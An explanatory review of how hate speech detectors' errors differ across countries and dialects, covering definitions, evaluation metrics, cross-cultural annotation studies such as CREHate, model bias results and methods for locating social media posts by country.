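# Hate speech detection across countries and dialects: measured gaps, their causes and remedies

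## What hate speech detectors do and how their errors can differ between countries

Hate speech detection is the automatic identification of text that attacks people because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or a similar characteristic. Social media companies, news sites and researchers use it to find a small number of abusive posts in more text than staff could read. A detector can be a classifier trained for the task, a commercial scoring service, or a language model given instructions. Detectors make mistakes, and their errors differ between countries, languages and dialects. One system may miss an insult in Hindi that it catches in English, flag harmless phrases in one dialect, and match the judgments of American readers more often than those of Singaporean readers. Measuring these differences requires first defining what counts as hate speech and what counts as an error.

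### Hate speech, offensive language and toxicity

Hate speech is an attack, abuse or threat aimed at people because of a group characteristic. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives "Venezuelans are useless" as one example in the scheme its annotators applied to 240,000 Twitter posts. Offensive language covers insults, threats and profanity that have no such target. The paper's example, from Nigeria, is "Stop spewing rubbish, fool," which insults one person for reasons unrelated to any group they belong to.

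Toxicity is a looser concept than hate speech. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the Perspective API scoring service, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. "Nobody with half a brain would read past your first line" would qualify, though it contains no swear word and mentions no group. Hate speech is generally toxic, but most toxic comments are not hate speech. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found some that aimed to study hate speech but measured toxicity without mentioning the mismatch. They also doubt the definition's claim that toxic comments drive people away, since one experiment found that people spend less time on a social media feed after toxic posts disappear from it.

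There is no universally accepted definition of hate speech. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) reports that laws, platform rules and research datasets define it differently, but almost all require that the text target a person or group for a protected characteristic and express hostility towards them. Definitions also differ on which characteristics are protected. The HateDay scheme includes political groups, so it counts "Greens are vermin", a German example, as hateful. A scheme that protects only religion, ethnicity and gender would label the same post as offensive language, so a detector built for one scheme would score lower when tested under the other.

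Hateful and offensive posts share much of their vocabulary, and offensive posts are far more common, so a detector that confuses the two even occasionally will fill its list of flagged posts with ordinary rudeness. Recent language models still confuse them. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS labelled offensive posts as hate speech more than half the time under almost every persona the researchers gave it. Alibaba's Qwen3 did so least, though it often labelled harmless posts as offensive. How rude a swear word sounds also varies from place to place, so a detector that treats profanity as hate will tend to penalise populations that swear more casually.

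### Three kinds of detector

A trained classifier usually begins as a small general-purpose language model. Its builders train it on thousands of posts labelled by annotators, adjusting its weights until its output matches those labels as closely as possible. The classifier then scores each new post from 0 to 1, with higher scores for posts that resemble the hateful ones in its training data. Most of the public classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tested are based on BERT, a 2018 Google model with about 110 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Such classifiers do best on posts like those in their training data and often do much worse on other datasets, partly because they learn to react to particular keywords and partly because they learn the labelling habits of one dataset. Tonneau and colleagues found no classifier made for Kenya on Hugging Face, the main public repository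 of models.

A scoring service does the same kind of work on a company's servers. Customers send text and get back a score, but can't see the model or its training data. The best-known is Perspective, which Jigsaw launched in 2017 and offered free, eventually in 18 languages. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day. It returns separate scores for toxicity, insult, threat and a few other attributes, of which "identity attack" comes closest to hate speech. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw will end the service after 31 December 2026 and won't help customers migrate. After that, nobody will be able to query the system behind published Perspective results. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text for later researchers to compare against.

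The existing replacements each have a drawback. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is also free, but the company can change the model behind it without changing its name. Detoxify, an open classifier, covers seven languages and was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma take a written policy as part of the input, so whoever writes the policy defines hate speech.

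The remaining kind of detector is a language model prompted zero-shot, meaning that it gets an instruction but no examples or training for the task. Tonneau and colleagues gave the model a post, asked it to classify the post as "hateful" or "non-hateful", and told it to return only the class. Because this produces a class and not a score, they asked three times per post and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score. Only four scores are possible (0, one third, two thirds and 1), so the ranking of posts is coarse. The two models they prompted, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, mostly did worse than the trained classifiers. Both date from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The more lasting difficulty with zero-shot prompting, in the literature that Girón and colleagues review, is that verdicts on the same post differ markedly between models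 and can change when the definition in the prompt changes.

### From a score to a decision

The system flags a post if its score is above a threshold that somebody has chosen. Researchers using Perspective have often picked 0.7, frequently without giving a reason. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a test set that was half toxic, and real streams of posts are not split that way, so a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that a post is toxic.

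The same threshold can also work differently across languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that Perspective scored at 0.10, while it scored the same insult in English at 0.97. A platform using a threshold of 0.7 for both languages would flag the English insult and miss the Hindi one.

To see how well a threshold works, an auditor compares the flags with the correct labels. Take 1,000 posts, 20 of them hateful, and a detector that flags 40:

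| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not hateful | 28 | 952 | 980 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 posts, 20 of them hateful, and flags 40, of which 12 are hateful. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, is 12 of 40, or 30%. Its recall, the share of hateful posts that it flags, is 12 of 20, or 60%. Its false negative rate, the share of hateful posts that it misses, is 8 of 20, or 40%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless posts that it flags, is 28 of 980, or about 2.9%.

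The false positive rate looks excellent and the precision looks poor, but both reflect the same 28 mistakes. The false positive rate divides them by the 980 harmless posts, while precision is the share of the detector's 40 flags that are correct. Precision also drops when hate speech is rarer, even if the detector's two error rates stay the same. Accuracy is misleading here, because this detector is right about 964 posts in 1,000, while one that never flagged anything would be right about 980.

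F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.40

Some studies instead report macro F1, the average of the F1 for hateful posts and the F1 for harmless ones. In the example, the harmless class has an F1 of 0.98, which raises the macro F1 to 0.69. An F1 from one study is therefore not comparable to a macro F1 from another.

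All these numbers are for a single threshold. A higher threshold would flag fewer posts, usually with better precision and always with the same or lower recall. Average precision measures the quality of the whole ranking, so it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. To compute it, evaluators sort the posts from highest score to lowest, calculate at each hateful post the share of posts up to and including it that are hateful, and average those shares. A perfect ranking gets 100%, and random scoring gets roughly the prevalence, the share of all posts that are hateful, which is 2% in the example.

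### What "inconsistent between countries" can mean

People use the word inconsistent for three different findings, and each needs its own kind of data.

A detector can have different error rates on text from different countries. To measure this, an auditor collects posts from each country, has people who know the country label them, and compares the measures above. Tonneau and colleagues did this for Twitter posts and found that Perspective had an average precision of 42.9% on posts from India and 12.3% on posts from the United States. Part of the gap reflects the larger share of hateful posts in the Indian sample. Because both the posts and the annotators differ between countries, a gap in scores does not by itself identify the cause.

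A detector's measured accuracy can also differ between countries when the posts and its verdicts stay the same, because annotators in each country label the posts differently. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 English posts, and used the majority verdict in each country as its label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts, so no detector could have matched every country on the rest. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, matched the American labels 80.6% of the time and the Singaporean labels 74.7%. In *NLPositionality* (2023), 484 volunteers rated 300 posts, and two older systems, Perspective and the trained classifier HateRoBERTa, also tended to agree more with Western participants. These models are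 now several generations old, but the same method can show whose judgement a newer detector resembles, though not whose judgement is right.

A detector can classify the same message differently when someone names a country or changes the dialect. *Personalisation or Prejudice?* (Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar, 2026) describes a post whose writer expects to hate almost any song sung by a girl. Llama 3.1 classified it as hate speech when told that the user was from the United States, but not when told that the user was from Saudi Arabia. Over the whole test set, instructing the model to adopt the identity of someone from a named country raised its false negative rate from 32% to 71%. Translating the posts into that country's language without naming the country left the rate at 32%, so in this model the country name caused the increase. The effect varied between models, and the false negative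 rate fell in two of the five tested.

A changed verdict is not automatically a mistake, because if Saudi and American annotators judge a message differently, a detector used in both countries perhaps should too. Piot and colleagues used the same correct labels for every country. That makes sense for testing whether merely naming a country affects the model's verdict, but it doesn't show whether people in that country would have agreed with any of the new verdicts.

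### Explicit and implicit bias

A detector shows explicit bias when its verdict changes because a country or nationality is stated, and implicit bias when its verdict changes because of the words, names or dialect in the post itself. Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Who Speaks Matters*, tested for both on 3,000 English sentences. To test explicit bias, they put a phrase such as "The Indian person said" in front of each sentence. To test implicit bias, they had a language model rewrite each sentence in a dialect, so that "let's go eat some food today" gained an opening "Chalo na", Hindi for "let's go". They counted how often the verdict flipped for five groups of speakers.

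Stating the speaker's ethnicity changed about 2% of verdicts from GPT-4-turbo, a strong model at the time, while changing the dialect changed between 8% and 11%. The small Llama-3-8B was often more sensitive to ethnicity than to dialect. Naming an African-American speaker changed 24% of its verdicts, and the dialect version changed 14%. British dialect affected GPT-4-turbo's verdicts about as much as Indian or Singaporean dialect did, so the changes were not limited to marginalised groups.

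One example printed by Malik and colleagues suggests that the implicit flip rates for dialects include some changes of meaning. The original sentence talks about shooting children, and the British version talks about giving them a bashing. The verdict changed from hateful to not hateful, perhaps partly because the sentence had become milder. The team's own spot checks found the rewrites faithful overall, though.

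Explicit bias is easier to look for, because an auditor can delete the country name and run the post again. Implicit bias comes from the post's wording, which an auditor can't delete and still have a post to classify. It is also the main way geography affects a trained classifier or a service like Perspective, since these receive the text without any information about where it came from. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Baker and colleagues, 2021) describes two resulting errors, in which the model responds to harmless words it should ignore or misses locally offensive terms it should have learned.

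### Legitimate speech removed, abuse left up

When a detector flags harmless posts, it suppresses legitimate speech, and some people stop taking part. When it misses hateful posts, it leaves the people they target unprotected, and some leave the platform. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) link the first harm to the false positive rate and the second to the false negative rate. They found both kinds of error in all five commercial services they audited. The services flagged replies that argued against hate speech, as well as slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed. They missed hate speech that contained no slurs or swear words. In *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), language models consistently rated abuse of disabled people as much less harmful in Hindi than in English, so the Hindi abuse is more likely to stay up.

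A detector can both remove a population's harmless posts and miss abuse, if it treats the population's everyday words as hateful and does not recognise its slurs. Changing the threshold will not help much in that case, because a lower threshold catches more abuse but removes more harmless posts, and a higher one does the opposite.

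## Deciding whose judgement is correct

An auditor can't blame a detector for a gap in accuracy until someone decides whose labels are correct. Lee and colleagues found GPT-4 six points closer to American labels than to Singaporean ones, but this means it performs worse for Singapore only if the Singaporean labels are correct.

The gap can nearly disappear when researchers write test sentences to be clear cases with fixed labels. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that on such sentences GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored 98.7% in English and 96.3% in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English. These scores show that GPT-4o-mini can read Singlish. They don't conflict with GPT-4's six-point gap, which arose on posts about which people often disagree.

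### One rulebook or each country's own judgement

An auditor can write one set of rules and have every annotator apply it, even if they disagree with it, or can ask people in each country what they find hateful. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. To show the contrast, they randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts.

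One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", and its members agreed with each other 73.9% of the time on average. A second group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition to go by, and agreed 72.5% of the time. A third group, which had detailed guidelines, agreed 93.7% of the time. The short definition alone did not increase agreement, and the people who received it seem to have kept applying their own views.

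The main argument for a rulebook is that it keeps the standard the same across countries. If German and Nigerian annotators apply the same detailed rules, a detector's lower score on Nigerian posts is unlikely to come from Nigerians being stricter. Tonneau and colleagues used one scheme for all of HateDay, and *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) also uses a single definition to test detectors that include Perspective and GPT-5.1. Platforms use rulebooks too. In 2021 a whistleblower shared 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators. Röttger and colleagues add that when annotators disagree under a rulebook, either someone has misapplied a rule or the rule needs rewriting, and that outsiders can read the rules and object to them.

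Written rules still depend on the judgement of whoever writes them. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Harmless Cursing or Hateful Comments* (2020) notes that European legislation counts promoting negative stereotypes about a group as hate speech, while other places, including the United States, do not. A post that spreads a stereotype about immigrants could be hateful under a rulebook based on European law and acceptable under one based on American law. Even long guidelines leave some posts undecided, and annotators then decide those by their own opinions.

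The first reason to ask people in each country is that they know the local context. Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, had people in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China label the same 300 memes, each in their own language. Only the German annotators judged the meme captioned "just in time for new year in cologne" hateful. New Year's Eve 2015 in Cologne led to about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and to a dispute over refugee policy. Annotators can't apply a rule against attacking migrants to this meme if they don't know enough about those events to see that it is about migrants.

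Labels based on annotators' own judgement are expensive to collect properly. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per post, and they cite a study that gathered labels from 641 people but for only 15 posts. With fewer annotators, it is hard to tell a real difference of belief from a careless mistake. Majority voting then discards the views of outvoted annotators, who may belong to the group under attack.

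*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) describes a middle option for content moderation, a rulebook for each region that draws on its own hate speech laws and political climate. This keeps the consistency of written rules without assuming that one country's rules suit all the others. It would work badly where the law leaves a group unprotected, because the rulebook would also leave that group out.

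Whose judgement counts as correct depends on what the audit is for. If a company enforces one policy worldwide, its detector should be judged against that policy, which requires a rulebook and annotators who know the country well enough to apply it. Someone who wants to know whether Singaporeans would accept a detector's decisions needs Singaporean opinions. Labelling a few hundred posts both ways is probably worth the extra cost, since it would show how far the policy departs from local opinion.

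### The same English posts in five countries

Lee and colleagues used each country's own judgements in their dataset, CREHate. They drew 980 posts from an existing collection with a mostly North American outlook. For the other 600, they asked residents of Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa which groups attract hatred locally and what words people use for them. They then searched Reddit and the YouTube comments of news channels for those words and kept 150 posts per country. They chose the posts so that roughly 40% to 48% of each country's set looked hateful to its own annotators, a far higher share than in an ordinary feed.

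The study had 1,061 annotators, and five people from each of the four countries and from the United States labelled every post. They saw a short definition of hate speech and were told to judge from their own cultural perspective and to think about how people of their nationality would see the post. Given the results for the short-definition group in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, these labels are best read as opinions. It remains unclear how much of the disagreement would persist if annotators had a detailed rulebook.

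Beyond the 56.2% of posts on which all five countries agreed, one country stood against four on 25.5%, and the remaining 18.3% split three to two. These shares set a ceiling for any detector that gives one verdict per post for the whole world. If it always sided with the majority of countries, it would match all five on the unanimous posts, four of five on the next group and three of five on the rest:

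0.562 × 100% + 0.255 × 80% + 0.183 × 60% ≈ 87.6%

So 87.6% is the best average accuracy such a detector could reach. GPT-4 averaged 78.2%.

Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average. Australia and Britain agreed most, at 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa least, at 74.0%. Because small panels can disagree by chance, Lee and colleagues measured how often random panels agreed. For each post, they drew two groups of five at random from the 25 annotations, regardless of country, and compared the groups' majority verdicts. Over 100,000 repetitions, the random groups agreed on 81% of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Agreement between Singapore and South Africa was 8.4 standard deviations below that average, far lower than chance would explain, while agreement between Australia and Britain was 3.2 above it.

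Annotators' country does affect their judgements, but by less than the headline figure suggests. Two random panels disagreed on about 19% of posts, and panels from two different countries disagreed on about 21%. Sorting annotators by country therefore added about two percentage points of disagreement on average, and seven for the most distant pair. Bui and colleagues ran the same check on memes and found a larger effect, perhaps because the countries they compared also differ in language. Random groups agreed on 79% of memes, groups from two different countries on 74%, and groups from the United States and India on 67%.

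Lee and colleagues also compared agreement with an index of cultural distance, which measures how far two countries' norms differ. Across the ten pairs of countries, the correlation was −0.658, so more distant countries tended to agree less. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four pairs that include Singapore have distances between 2.2 and 3.8, while the other six are all below 0.5. The correlation mostly reflects the finding that Singapore's labels differed from the rest. Among the four Singapore pairs, Singapore and South Africa had the smallest distance but also the lowest agreement.

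Recruitment may also partly explain why Singapore stands out. Lee and colleagues found the Singaporean annotators through Tictag, the Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and everyone else through Prolific. About 60% of the Singaporeans were in their twenties, compared with 3% of the Americans. The team acknowledges that relying on a single platform per country may have biased the labels.

To find out why countries disagreed, two of the researchers went through 400 of the 692 disputed posts and assigned each a likely reason. Ambiguity accounted for 44.3% and subjective reactions for 37.5%. Sarcasm was the most common single reason, followed by personal bias on divisive topics and then swearing. The assigned reasons are partly guesswork, since nobody asked the annotators, and the two researchers agreed only moderately before discussion (a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1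 is perfect agreement).

Some of the disagreement seems to come from missing knowledge. One of the posts is a joke about trees in Harlem that relies on a racist comparison of Black people to monkeys. Annotators in four countries called it hateful, but those in South Africa did not, though 77% of the South African annotators were Black. They may well have been unaware that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York. The "I don't know" answers also suggest missing knowledge. On the posts collected from South Africa, Australians chose that answer about 14% of the time and South Africans about 4%.

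An auditor should treat disagreement caused by missing local knowledge differently from a clash of values. If outsiders miss the meaning of a post, their verdict is less informed, and the label should come from people who know the place. If everyone understands the post and they still disagree, someone has to choose whose standard applies. Bui and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of disagreement for the memes that Americans and Indians judged differently, by asking seven people with ties to both countries to explain each case. Sensitivity about minority groups and differing social norms made up 53.6% of the explanations. Historical context and stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries made up 31%. Ambiguity accounted for 10.3%, and language errors for the rest.

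### Which countries' labels the models matched

Lee and colleagues tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4, so its results are out of date. They gave it and four other models the same definition the annotators had seen, and averaged the results over five wordings of the question and both orders of the answers. The table gives the percentage of posts on which each system matched each country's label. The last row is for CALM, a newer system.

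| System | Britain | United States | Australia | South Africa | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.7 | 80.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.5 | 70.6 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 71.9 |
| Orca 2 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 68.6 |
| Flan-T5 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 68.4 | 68.2 |
| OPT | 66.3 | 69.3 | 64.7 | 66.9 | 64.1 |
| CALM (2026) | 85.0 | 85.3 | 83.2 | 83.4 | 81.4 |

GPT-4 and OPT were closest to American labels and furthest from Singaporean ones. GPT-3.5 was closer to Singaporean labels than to American ones. Flan-T5 matched American labels least, and on the 600 locally collected posts it matched Singaporean labels best. Only some models, including the strongest, therefore leaned towards American labels.

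Lee and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's gap arose because Singaporean annotators agreed with one another less than Americans did, since inconsistent labels are harder to match. They looked only at posts on which all five of a country's annotators had agreed. GPT-4 matched 95.25% of the unanimous American labels and 87.11% of the unanimous Singaporean ones, so the gap grew from six points to eight. They concluded that the bias lies in the model. That seems right for GPT-4, though the unanimous posts differed between countries. On the same test, GPT-3.5 did better on Singapore (85.1%) than on the United States (82.6%).

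They also told GPT-4 which country to judge for, with phrases such as "in Singapore" or "as a person raised up in Singapore". This changed between 6.5% and 8% of its verdicts, but its agreement with Singaporean labels fell from 74.65% to 73.27%, and its agreement with American labels fell from 80.64% to 80.26% when told to judge for the US. Bui and colleagues likewise saw no benefit from naming the country in tests of image-reading models.

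Those models, all from 2024, strongly favoured American judgements. Bui and colleagues ran five of them on the memes in each of the five languages, with and without the caption typed into the prompt. In 42 of the 50 combinations, the model's answers were closest to the American labels. On the English memes, GPT-4o matched 75.8% of the American labels and 63.1% of the Indian ones. Writing the prompt in the local language made no meaningful difference.

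CALM is the most recent system in the table. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) built it by adding modules to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B that process cultural cues separately from a post's content, then training the whole system. Its gap between American and Singaporean labels is 3.9 points, compared with 6.0 for GPT-4, though the comparison isn't quite fair because GPT-4 had no training on the task. CALM performs much better than GPT-4 and was built specifically to handle cultural differences, but the order of the countries is the same, with the United States first and Singapore last.

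*NLPositionality* covered far more countries but used far fewer ratings. The researchers averaged each volunteer group's ratings of each post and calculated the correlation between those averages and a system's output. A correlation of 1 means that the system's output rose and fell exactly with the group's opinion, and 0 means that the two were unrelated. The table shows the results for Perspective and GPT-4, by the region where the raters had lived longest.

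| Region | Ratings | Perspective | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 4,025 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Protestant Europe | 387 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| African and Islamic countries | 234 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Catholic Europe | 183 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Confucian countries | 154 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Orthodox Europe | 139 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| West and South Asia | 116 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Latin America | 65 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
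| Baltic countries | 54 | −0.08 | 0.46 |

Agreement with Perspective was highest among raters from English-speaking countries, but it was not consistently higher in Western countries than elsewhere. Raters from African and Islamic countries agreed with it more than those from Catholic Europe did. Agreement with GPT-4 was highest among raters from Confucian countries (a label that covers China, Japan, South Korea and some of their neighbours) and lowest among those from Orthodox Europe. White raters had the lowest correlation with Perspective of any ethnic group (0.29, against 0.35 for Asian raters and 0.39 for Latino raters). Native and non-native speakers of English had almost the same correlation, at 0.33 and 0.32.

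Small samples explain some of these differences, and they can make a correlation too high or too low. The 54 Baltic ratings cover at most 54 of the 300 posts, so the correlations of −0.08 and 0.46 are both unreliable. The English-speaking group had about 13 ratings per post. Averaging that many gives a steadier result than a single rating, and steadier ratings correlate better with almost any sensible system. Some of the advantage of English-speaking countries may therefore come from the number of volunteers. Other systems did clearly agree more with native English speakers. Rewire, a commercial hate speech service, had a correlation of 0.60 with their ratings and 0.39 with everyone else's.

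### Classifiers tested on another culture's posts

CREHate keeps the language the same and varies the judges. Lee, Jung and Oh (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers are Culturally Insensitive*, instead varied the classifier and treated each culture's own labels as correct. They trained separate classifiers on Korean, English and Arabic datasets, machine-translated each test set into the other two languages, and ran the classifiers for those languages on the translations.

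The classifiers had F1 scores between 0.81 and 0.87 on their own test sets, but only between 0.45 and 0.60 on translated posts. These look like macro F1 scores, because the F1 for hateful posts alone would be far lower at the reported miss rates. The Arabic classifier scored 0.49 on the Korean posts, where a classifier that flagged nothing would have scored about 0.41.

The classifiers flagged few posts from other cultures, so nearly all of their decline in performance came from missed hate speech. The Korean classifier missed 32% of hateful Korean posts, while the English one missed 76% of the same posts in translation and the Arabic one missed 91%. False positive rates fell from 3–9% on posts from the classifiers' own cultures to 1–5% on translated posts.

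Whether a classifier missed a hateful post often depended on whom the post targeted. The English classifier missed 32% of Korean hate speech against Black people, close to the Korean classifier's 27%, because its training data contained plenty of such posts. It missed more than 85% of the posts against Chinese people and Korean Chinese, who are major targets in the Korean data but minor ones in the English data. The Korean and Arabic classifiers missed over 95% of English posts mocking the victims of mass shootings, while the English classifier missed 23%.

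Lee, Jung and Oh also suspect that cultures have different standards for what counts as hate speech. The English classifier did not flag one Korean post, labelled hateful in Korea, which says that women who insist on equality should accept conscription. But the study's design can't separate differing standards from other causes. The researchers found that only about 70% of a sample of the translations conveyed the original meaning properly, although they found no link between translation quality and F1. Each dataset also has its own labelling rules. And only about a tenth of the posts in the Arabic test set were hateful, against 42% in the English one, so a classifier trained on similar Arabic data may have learned to flag few posts, regardless of cultural standards.

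*When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) covers classifiers and datasets in 14 languages and finds that similarity between two languages is the best predictor of how well a classifier carries over from one to the other. It describes shared cultural patterns as a complementary factor but does not measure cultural similarity directly. It also names differences in annotation criteria between datasets as a possible influence on its results, so part of any loss of accuracy between two datasets may come from how the datasets were labelled.

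### Disagreement inside a country

There is strong evidence against using a single label to represent a whole country's judgement. Lee and colleagues measured agreement within each country with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was highest in the United States, at 0.46, and lowest in Singapore, at 0.34. In *Seeing Hate Differently*, Cai and Zafarani (2025) re-examined the individual CREHate annotations and found that two Singaporeans agreed with each other less often than a Singaporean agreed with an American.

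*Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual* (2018), an earlier and broader study, reports a similar pattern in 18,125 ratings of social media comments by crowd workers in 50 countries. The differences between countries were highly significant, but the differences between individual raters were larger.

In *Online hate ratings vary by extremes*, Salminen, Almerekhi and colleagues (2019) analysed 5,665 ratings of 1,133 comments and found that raters agreed more at the two ends of the hate scale than in the middle. The same seems to hold across countries. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries about harmful content. According to Röttger and colleagues, respondents in every country saw support for mass murder or human trafficking as very harmful, while views on sexually explicit language varied strongly. So country-specific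 labels matter most for cases in the middle, where individuals in the same country also differ most.

A more serious problem is that the majority in a country may be judging posts about a minority it dislikes. One CREHate post complains that Malays act "holier than thou" and calls their attitude sickening. Australian and British annotators labelled it hateful, but the majority of Singaporean annotators did not. Most Malays in Singapore are Muslims, and about 5% of the Singaporean annotators were, so a panel of five would usually have included none. Perhaps Singaporeans know from experience that this is ordinary grumbling, or perhaps the people it insults weren't on the panel. An auditor can't tell which from the country label, and if the label is wrong, a detector that copies it perfectly will leave such posts up.

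*Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) examines 1.76 million comments from Singapore, in English, Chinese and Malay, that mention any of eleven identity groups. The three language communities differed most in whom they attacked, and less in how and why. The researchers used language models as annotators, and different models agreed only moderately on which comments were hateful, with a kappa of about 0.42. They therefore treat the overall share of hateful comments as poorly defined and rely on relative patterns instead. An auditor who used a model to label comments to save money would have the same problem.

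One response is to predict each person's judgement instead of each country's. Cai and Zafarani tried this on CREHate. GPT-5, without training on the task, predicted individual annotators' labels correctly 71% of the time. Small classifiers fine-tuned on the data reached about 76%, and Cai and Zafarani's own method, which models combinations of traits such as nationality, religion and gender, reached 77.4%. With the older Llama 2, adding a person's background, including country, religion and gender, did not improve accuracy (56.8%, against 57.2% without it), but adding the person's earlier labels raised it to 61.5%.

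Predicting each person's judgement is of little use to a moderator, who has to leave a post up or take it down for everyone. Country labels are still informative, because a majority vote cancels out some of the individual variation and the random-group test shows that countries still differ afterwards. But an auditor who uses them should recruit more than five people per country, keep every individual vote, and include members of the groups under attack among the voters. The auditor should also report a detector's accuracy separately for posts on which a country's annotators agreed. Errors on those posts are hard to blame on the labels, whereas one different volunteer could have reversed the label on a post that split three to two.

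## Collecting text by country and comparing the scores

After deciding whose labels to use, an auditor needs to collect posts for those people to label. The posts have to come from the right country and resemble what people there ordinarily write. Shortcuts on either point can create a false gap between two countries or hide a real one.

### Working out where a post comes from

Much of this research uses Twitter, now X, where researchers have mainly located posts by geotags, which authors can attach to mark a place, or by the location field on the author's profile. Geotags are accurate but rare. *Just Another Day on Twitter* (Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues, 2023) collected all 375 million tweets published in 24 hours of September 2022, and only 0.5% had a geotag. A fifth of the geotagged tweets came from the United States, while geotags are scarce in many low- and middle-income countries.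 HateDay is drawn from the same collection, and its figures imply about 193,000 posts from Kenya that day. At a rate of 0.5%, fewer than 1,000 of them would have a geotag, and about two of those would be hateful.

The profile field covers far more people, but they can type anything into it. A geocoding service such as Google's can turn "Nairobi" into Kenya, but it can't get a country from an empty field. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* used this method and obtained a country for only about 25% of users. It therefore bases its main results on language samples, which cover every tweet, and uses the country samples as a secondary check.

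When users supply both a profile location and geotags, researchers can compare the two. *The Shapes of the Fourth Estate During the Pandemic* (2023) did so at country level for 1,077,887 users, treating the geotags as correct. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Geotagging Behavior on Twitter* (2019) measured the distance between the profile location and the nearest geotag for 2.7 million users. The distance was 100 miles or more for 41% of them, though many of those people may still have been in the right country. *Where in the World are You?* (2013) concludes that placing users in a country is more likely to succeed than placing them in a city, so location errors should distort an audit of cities more than an audit of countries.

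People who reveal their location may also write differently from those who don't. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein (2015), in *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data*, found differences in language between posts located by GPS and posts located by user profile, partly because the users differed in age and gender. An auditor who uses geotags in one country and profiles in another could mistake that difference for a national one. Auditors should use the same method in every country, though the sample will still represent only people whose location can be identified.

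Since November 2025, X has offered a third clue by labelling each profile with the country or region where the account seems to operate, inferred from its IP addresses. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) covers 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States, half of them chosen because X placed them elsewhere. Nigeria was the most common label in that half. An audit based on stated locations would count all of these accounts as American. Before the labels appeared, the mismatched accounts posted less toxic content than the others but more scams and cryptocurrency promotion, so including many of them would probably make American posts look less toxic than they are. Some of their owners may have moved abroad.

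X lets users show a region instead of a country on their location label, and "Africa" was among the five most common labels on the mismatched accounts. Fortune (2025) reported that X placed the verified account of the American author Hank Green in Japan, and noted that travel or a VPN, which disguises a user's IP address, could cause such errors. Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) warns that the labels put users at risk of privacy violations and of repression from abroad, so an auditor who uses them should probably store the country and discard the account name. Chuai and colleagues estimate that disclosure cut the activity of mismatched accounts by 13.1%, so posts from before and after the labels are not quite comparable.

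### Reposts and prolific accounts

Half of the tweets that Pfeffer and colleagues collected were retweets. If an auditor keeps reposts, a single popular message can appear hundreds of times, and if the detector misclassifies it, that one mistake is counted each time. HateDay and the 2026 audit both exclude reposts.

A few prolific accounts can cause a similar distortion. About 0.44% of the accounts active that day wrote half of all the tweets. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, the 30,000 American posts came from 27,856 accounts, but the 30,000 Kenyan posts came from only 13,760. This had little effect on the hateful Kenyan posts, since 57 accounts wrote the 59 posts. In a smaller collection, one prolific user could write much of the hate speech collected from a country, so capping the number of posts per account is a sensible precaution.

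### Random posts or keyword matches

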